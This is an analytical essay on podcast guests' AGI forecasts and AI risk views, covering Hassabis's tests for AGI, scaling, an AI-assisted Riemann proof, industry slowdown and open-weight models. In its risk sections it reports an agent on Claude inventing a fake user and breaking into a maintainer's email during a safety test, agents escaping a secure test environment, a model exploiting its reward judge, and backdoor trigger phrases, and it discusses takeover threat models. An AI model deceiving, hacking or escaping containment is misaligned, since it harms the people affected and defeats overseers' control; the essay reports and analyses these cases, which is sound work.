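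The dates are a poor guide to which guests disagreed. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and Pichai's "slightly after" 2030 is close to the middle of that forecast. Lambert and Pichai named almost the same date but may have meant different achievements. An agent that worked unsupervised for a week might meet Lambert's definition and still lack the inventiveness that Hassabis requires. Hassabis was therefore considerably more optimistic than Lambert, since he gave even odds on something much harder by about the same year.

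### Hassabis's tests for AGI

Hassabis proposed two ways to check an AI system for gaps. One is to test it on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. The other is to give a few hundred of the world's best experts a month or two with it to look for an obvious flaw.

Fridman objected that experts would quickly take the system's abilities for granted and focus on its mistakes, and that people have obvious flaws too, such as his own way of talking. The objection is fair, because no single person could do well on every one of tens of thousands of tasks or satisfy a few hundred specialists in different subjects. Hassabis's standard is closer to what people can do collectively than to what any one person can do.

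He also wanted to see feats like "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which no human expert would have expected. He thought an AGI should go beyond finding a new strategy and invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, or a new hypothesis about physics. One physics test would be to give the system only material written before 1900 and see whether it could come up with special and general relativity, as Einstein did. Hassabis would want several such feats, in more than one field.

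The cut-off date deals with Tao's concern, raised a few weeks earlier, that a model that seems to rediscover an old law may have had it in its training data. But there is far less text from before 1900 than today's models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little material, not because it lacked imagination. Einstein also had fifteen more years of physics to draw on than the model would, since he published general relativity in 1915.

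These tests reflect Hassabis's view that posing a really good conjecture is harder than proving one. A good conjecture splits the possible explanations roughly in half, so researchers learn a lot whether it turns out true or false. It must also be testable with the technology they have. He said that systems in 2025 clearly could not pose such conjectures, and he doubted that adding a simple search to a language model would be enough.

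### Whether AI can learn any pattern in nature

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis had conjectured that a learning algorithm on a non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. "Efficiently" here means in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

Hassabis's argument starts from two DeepMind successes. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and he put the number of possible protein structures at around 10^300, far too many for any computer to check. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned models of their problems that guided their search. Hassabis thinks this works because natural things are not random. Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and the planets we see are the ones whose orbits lasted. He calls this "survival of the stablest". If the things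 that survive occupy only a small, structured part of the possibilities, a neural network can learn that structure. He also pointed to Veo 3, Google's video model, which learned from videos to show liquids moving fairly realistically without anyone programming in the physics.

Hassabis allowed some exceptions. The factors of a large number may follow no pattern, in which case there is nothing to learn and a quantum computer might be necessary. Chaotic systems might also be difficult. This second exception is a problem for his conjecture, because chaos is part of nature. In a chaotic system, a small error δ in the starting measurements grows roughly as δ·e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant of the system. Each extra day of forecast therefore requires measurements more accurate by the same factor, and a better algorithm can't supply them. DeepMind's weather models beat traditional ones,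 as he said, but they are still subject to this limit. If he excludes chaotic systems because they have no learnable pattern, the conjecture comes close to saying that AI can learn whatever is learnable.

His argument from speed is weak too. He took the fact that proteins fold in milliseconds as a reason to think an ordinary computer can solve the problem. But physics is quantum mechanical, so a process that nature completes quickly may still take an ordinary computer a very long time to simulate. AlphaFold shows that ordinary computers can predict protein structure quickly, but not that they can do the same for the rest of nature.

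Hassabis also connected the conjecture with P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. The connection is loose because P versus NP is about the hardest cases of a problem, and if Hassabis is right, evolution has made it unnecessary for us to solve those cases.

### Whether scaling continues

Neither Google executive expected progress to stall. Pichai saw "significant headroom" in pre-training, post-training and the compute a model uses while answering. The main limit was compute. Google's mid-sized Pro models reached 80 to 90% of the ability of its largest design, Ultra, which would have been much slower and more expensive to run. The models people used most might therefore be a few months behind what Google could build.

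Hassabis also saw a lot of room, and was not very worried about running out of human-written data, because there was enough to build simulations that generate more. But he gave scaling existing methods about a 50% chance of being enough for AGI, and said that roughly half of DeepMind's resources went into new ideas. He said he rather liked it when the work got harder, because Google and DeepMind had produced 80 to 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, an estimate of his own that favors his company.

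His two 50% figures are compatible. Together they imply that his odds of AGI by 2030 if scaling is enough and his odds if new ideas are necessary must average 50%, though he didn't spell this out. If he put the first at 80%, for example, he would have to put the second at 20%. His confidence in 2030 probably depended mostly on scaling being enough.

### Tao's forecasts and the Riemann hypothesis

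Between the two Google interviews, Fridman talked to the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained why long proofs were difficult for language models. If a model goes wrong at one step in ten, it has a 12% chance of getting through a 20-step proof. Tao also thought that models lacked a sense of "smell", the feeling that an approach is making a problem easier or harder. Mathematicians don't publish their failed attempts, so models have little to learn this from.

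According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, he made several predictions:

- AI would not be good enough for that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad in the time allowed. This was wrong within weeks, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard.
- AI would contribute to research-level papers by 2026. He thought this had already begun, and he was right.
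- AI might propose a meaningful conjecture linking two apparently unrelated subjects before the end of the decade. This one still has time to run.

Speaking about mathematics in general, not AI, he also said that the Riemann hypothesis was "so far out of reach" that a breakthrough in some other area of mathematics would probably have to come first. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. On 20 November 2026, 17 months after the podcast remark, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed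 it the next day with several checking programs.

Lean greatly reduces Tao's problem of accumulating errors. Even at one mistake per million lines, a proof of this length would contain about 17 mistakes, but the checker rejects a faulty step and the model can try again.

The proof goes beyond what Hassabis expected "soon" in July 2025, when he thought AI might "eventually" solve a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. But solving famous problems was never one of Hassabis's tests for AGI. Riemann posed this one, and people chose to work on it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that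 Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. That suggestion may well have been creative, but it helped answer an existing question rather than pose a new one.

The proof also falls short of Hassabis's expectation that an AGI would explain its discoveries to the best human scientists, as a chess champion can explain a brilliant move to a weaker player. He said that being able to explain something simply is part of intelligence. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

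### Hassabis's later forecasts

Hassabis had already brought his AGI date forward before the Riemann proof. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The middle of the June range is mid-2030, about the same as his 2025 estimate, and the middle of the October range is spring 2029, a little over a year earlier. He attached no probability to the new range.

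The report gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, Demis Hassabis's drug-discovery company, as one of his reasons. This is weak evidence, because success in designing drugs would not show that a single system can match the whole brain. Isomorphic had also not yet started its first human trial, though it had raised $2.1 billion in May.

His view of what AI still lacked had changed less than his predicted date for AGI. According to 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), in June 2026 he described learning to ask questions as AI's next hurdle and said that agents needed lasting memory, which longer inputs would not give them. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* notes that he was still proposing an "Einstein Test" in October.

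### AI as a remote worker

Lambert returned to the show around the start of February 2026, together with Sebastian Raschka, and used a stricter definition. He said people had objected to his old one and told him that AGI should be able to do most of the work people do on computers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he calls a remote worker "a fairly reasonable example" and says that language models could not yet replace one. The models he had counted as AGI in 2025 no longer qualified because he had changed the definition, not because he had become more pessimistic about the technology. He also said he didn't find the AGI and ASI thresholds particularly useful.

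Fridman preferred the milestone of a "superhuman coder" that can do all the programming in AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that includes this milestone, had moved its estimate back to 2031, and Fridman expected it later still. Lambert doubted that such a coder would appear, because he expected AI's abilities to stay uneven. Models were already excellent at building websites but bad at writing software that trains a model across many GPUs, since their training data contained few examples of it. He thought full automation of programming was less than ten years away and automation of research more than ten.

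A remote worker also has to operate ordinary software, and Lambert said that the 2025 demonstrations of models doing this had all been bad. He thought existing methods might automate programming but go no further, in which case using a computer as a person does would take new ideas. But he expected models to keep improving for several years with existing ideas, because he saw so many obvious flaws left to fix.

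## The risks of AI and what would reduce them

Fridman asked Pichai and Hassabis for their p(doom), and neither gave a number. Fridman put his own at about 10%. He was thinking of AGI followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far better than humans at almost everything), but he gave no time limit and did not explain how he reached the figure.

Pichai was optimistic but thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript words this differently in the preview at the start of the episode, where he seems to deny that the risk is high. The version in the main conversation makes more sense, because he goes straight on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity". He was separating the danger before anyone responds from the danger that remains afterwards:

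chance of doom = underlying risk × chance that the response fails

If the underlying risk were 30% and the response failed one time in three, the overall risk would be Fridman's 10%, so the two of them may not have disagreed.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis declined to put a number on the risk from AI, saying it would imply a precision nobody has. He would say only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He didn't know what AI systems would be able to do, how fast they would improve or how easy they would be to control. Given this uncertainty and the high stakes, he thought "cautious optimism" was the only rational approach.

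A range would have met his objection about precision. "Not negligible" could mean 1% or 40%, which call for very different policies. His reasons also don't fully support his conclusion. Somebody could accept all of them and still want to pause AI development for ten years, because a pause would only delay most of the benefits, while the destruction of civilisation would be permanent. Hassabis could fairly reply that people would also die because of the delay, since he expects AI to help cure diseases.

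Fridman told Pichai that people should also count the chance of doom without AI, since AI might prevent wars over scarce resources and protect civilisation from other threats. Pichai agreed, and Hassabis later said he would be really worried about climate, ageing and resources if AI were not on its way. The comparison is right in principle, but Fridman's 10% estimate of the chance that AI destroys civilisation makes it hard for AI to lower the total risk. It could do so only if the other threats added up to more than 10%. If they came to 20%, AI would have to cut them to about 11% just to keep the total risk the same. Ageing kills people but doesn't threaten civilisation, and climate change is slow enough that it is more a reason to build AI eventually than to build it quickly.

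### Whether alarm brings its own remedy

Pichai thought that a high risk would partly correct itself. His argument has three steps:

1. If AI is very dangerous, people will at some point see it.
2. Seeing the danger will unite them.
3. Once united, they can solve the problem.

He said that, in his experience of running a large organisation, people with the same goal and the right incentives can achieve "pretty much anything". He admitted that it is very hard to organise all of humanity that way.

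By late 2026, some leading researchers saw a danger. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in November that ASI was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). But Pichai's argument depends on people everywhere seeing the danger early enough to act.

Paul Christiano doubts that they will have long. He helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he worried that AI companies might not notice when things start to go wrong. By then they might also be unable to slow down, because somebody could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts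 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He acknowledged that few people share this view.

The companies did unite quickly, at least in public. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Hassabis agreed, saying that the details needed work but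 the "direction is correct", Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported. This is the best evidence for Pichai's argument, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

The American government did not join in. Two days later, Trump called the fear of AI destroying the world a hoax and compared it with warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). That comparison is awkward for Pichai, because decades of climate warnings have not united humanity. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Trump also claimed to be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy.

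Competition law may also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down. On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that rivals who agree to go slower are illegally giving their customers less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw no need to wait for one. The subscribers' lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. The lawyer shares the companies' alarm but wants to block their response, which counts against the idea that seeing the danger unites people.

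Even a united humanity might not know how to control ASI. Christiano thinks no single existing approach has more than a 50% chance of working, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while improving themselves. People could still agree to stop developing ASI, which requires no technical breakthrough. Pichai's argument would then hold, provided they could detect anyone who continued.

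Believing Pichai also carries a risk. Alarm leads people to act only if they think that action depends on them. If governments and companies assume that humanity will rise to the occasion, each has less reason to take expensive precautions.

### Misuse and loss of control

Fridman asked Hassabis whether to worry more about people misusing AI or about AI acting on its own. Hassabis thought the two risks were equally important but would arise over different timescales. He said individuals or rogue states could use a general-purpose technology for harm, and that as AI systems became more autonomous, their makers would have to keep them within limits and under control. Fridman was more worried about people misusing AI.

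Hassabis strongly favours open science, and DeepMind has shared AlphaFold with researchers, but the risk of misuse makes openness difficult. He wanted good actors to be able to build on powerful systems without giving bad actors access, and said he had not heard a clear solution. He suggested that AI could give early warning of biological or nuclear threats, but only if that AI was itself reliable, which depends on solving the problem of control.

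He also wanted perhaps ten times as much research into measuring and reducing the risks, and some basic safety standards agreed between at least the United States and China. He did not say how much research is being done now, so it is hard to tell how much more he wanted.

Hassabis hoped that countries would take the last steps towards AGI together, in something like the European physics laboratory CERN, and thought a secret weapons programme like the Manhattan Project would be very dangerous. Countries would have to agree on when those last steps had begun, which would be difficult when even the podcast's guests could not agree on what AGI is. Hassabis also thought cooperation was difficult in the political climate of 2025. In the meantime, he tried to stay on good terms with the heads of rival laboratories because he expected to need those contacts when things became more serious.

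### Takeover by AI, or by a few people

Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was "not too worried about AI takeover" and that humans would definitely still be around in a thousand years. He argued that people are bad at judging distant risks but tend to work things out when a risk becomes immediate. He also thought physical constraints, which he did not specify, would prevent AI from improving itself to the point where it could kill everyone. His argument overlaps with Pichai's, and it is less reassuring than it seems. Lambert allowed that something very bad could leave "way fewer humans", which could still be doom by Fridman's definition because that requires only the end of civilisation.

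Christiano is far more pessimistic. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would run things as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought many people would probably die. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

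Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions. In that case, he put the chance of ASI within the year at about one in three. If a takeover that soon would require ASI, his figures imply a chance well over 30% that ASI would lead to one.

His main reason is that training rewards models for high scores, not for wanting to help people. DeepSeek ran into a small version of this problem when R1 began to exploit the neural network that judged its answers. Field recounts a more alarming example from Christiano, about a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers got in the way, the agent invented another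 user to vouch for the request and broke into a maintainer's email. It did this to get past an obstacle to its task, which required no general desire for power. But people did find out, so the episode is better evidence that models will deceive than that they can avoid detection for long.

Christiano also thinks that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for humans to control. If so, Lambert's physical constraints may not help much, since the agent in the test did its damage without a body. The constraints could still slow AI down and give people time to react. The two men disagree mostly about speed. Lambert said in early 2026 that full automation of AI research was more than ten years away. If he is right, Christiano's one-in-three estimate is much too high.

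Neither has strong evidence. Humans have survived every threat so far, but none of those threats could make plans against them. Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check the answers, which they can't do in the same way for a plan to defeat an army.

Dylan Patel feared people more than machines. He thought very powerful people would want to connect their brains to AGI, and that a few hundred people, or perhaps a few million, might rule everyone else. He called this "techno-fascism". But he mostly expected companies to use AI for profit, which would make goods more plentiful and reduce suffering.

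His argument does not depend on the brain implants, because a small group that controlled enough obedient AI workers and weapons would have less need of other people's labour or consent. The usual remedy for a takeover by AI is to make AI obey its owners, but that would not reduce this danger and could increase it. Patel's fear is also in tension with his view that the world is most peaceful when one country dominates, because a large American lead in AI would give a great deal of power to whoever controlled it.

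### Racing and safety testing

Lambert thought one of DeepSeek's big advantages was that it released models almost as soon as it had trained them, because AI was improving so fast that a model looked best on the day its training finished. Anthropic held internal reviews and let the British government's safety institute test its models before releasing them. Patel said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had waited months for release, and passed on a San Francisco rumour that Anthropic was holding back a reasoning model better than OpenAI's o3. He added that safety matters more once a model carries out tasks, because it might do something nobody asked for.

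Fridman concluded that DeepSeek would probably push American companies to lower their standards. He compared this with the space race, in which he thought the Soviet Union put a man in space first partly because it took more risks. Lambert replied that Amodei hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that do well on safety set a standard that others then match.

AI companies are under real competitive pressure. At the start of December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, so an American company that spent three extra months on testing could lose its whole lead. Huamani reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

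But in late September, OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. Fortune also covered the subscribers' case in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

So competition does not always keep a company from pausing. But the second pause came two weeks after OpenAI and its main rivals had endorsed a slower pace, which made waiting less risky than usual, and the escapes gave the company an unusually obvious reason to stop. Only a long pause while competitors kept releasing models would show that Fridman was wrong about competitive pressure.

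### Hidden values and persuasion

Running an open-weight model on your own computer keeps your data away from its maker, but the maker still chose how to train it. Patel worried that a company or government could build in behaviour that users would not notice. A model that writes software might insert a security hole known only to its maker, or a chatbot might steer people towards certain opinions. He compared this with a back door in Linux software that an engineer found because a program was taking half a second too long. He remembered it as ten years old, but the case that fits his description dates from 2024, and the engineer found it within weeks.

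A language model is harder to inspect than ordinary software because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than lines of code that a person can read. Lambert described Anthropic research in which certain phrases planted in the training text could later trigger different behaviour. Testers who don't know the phrase might never trigger that behaviour. He doubted that anyone was doing this in a commercial model, and Patel did not believe DeepSeek had. Models can also pick up values by accident. Patel gave the mild example of American spelling, which models spread because so much of the internet is American.

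Patel agreed with Altman that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman in general. If so, a company could train a model to win people over to the company's ideals well before anyone built AGI. Lambert added that people are used to talking with other people, and that nobody knows how much a machine that can hold a conversation can influence them.

Both guests compared this with the recommendation systems that keep people scrolling on social media. Lambert saw no reason a company could not train a language model to maximise time spent in a chat app. Patel said that users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, already spent about two hours per session. If his figure is right, chatbots can hold people's attention, but that would not show that they can change people's opinions. A chatbot with a hidden agenda would also have to be subtle,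 because users who noticed the agenda could switch to another chatbot.

### The case for open models

Lambert wanted AI to be open because he did not trust companies that asked the public to trust them. If AI was going to be the most powerful technology of his lifetime, he wanted more people, including governments and researchers in other fields, to understand it and have a say in it. This is also his employer's mission, but he did not claim that openness would always be the answer.

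He also thought it would be hard to stop. DeepSeek's famous training run cost about $5.6 million, and he asked how many organisations could afford a hundred times that, $560 million, to have the best open model in the world. If American companies stopped releasing open models, someone abroad would continue, and the United States might be less prepared. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a more nationalistic view, that the world's standard open model should be American.

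The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that people could misuse them. A company can cut off a dangerous customer who uses its model over the internet, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Safety training offers limited protection, because it gets a model to refuse requests without removing the dangerous information from the model. Patel said determined users could eventually get GPT to explain how to make anthrax, since its makers had not filtered that information out of the training data. People who have the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

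Lambert's point that others will release models anyway is a good reason to doubt that a ban would work, but it is a weaker defence of any particular release. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was behind China's Kimi when it came out, so it probably gave bad actors little they could not already download. The first company to release a model with a new and dangerous ability could not use that defence.

Open weights also only partly address Patel's fear of rule by a few, because few people can afford the GPUs to run a model at large scale.
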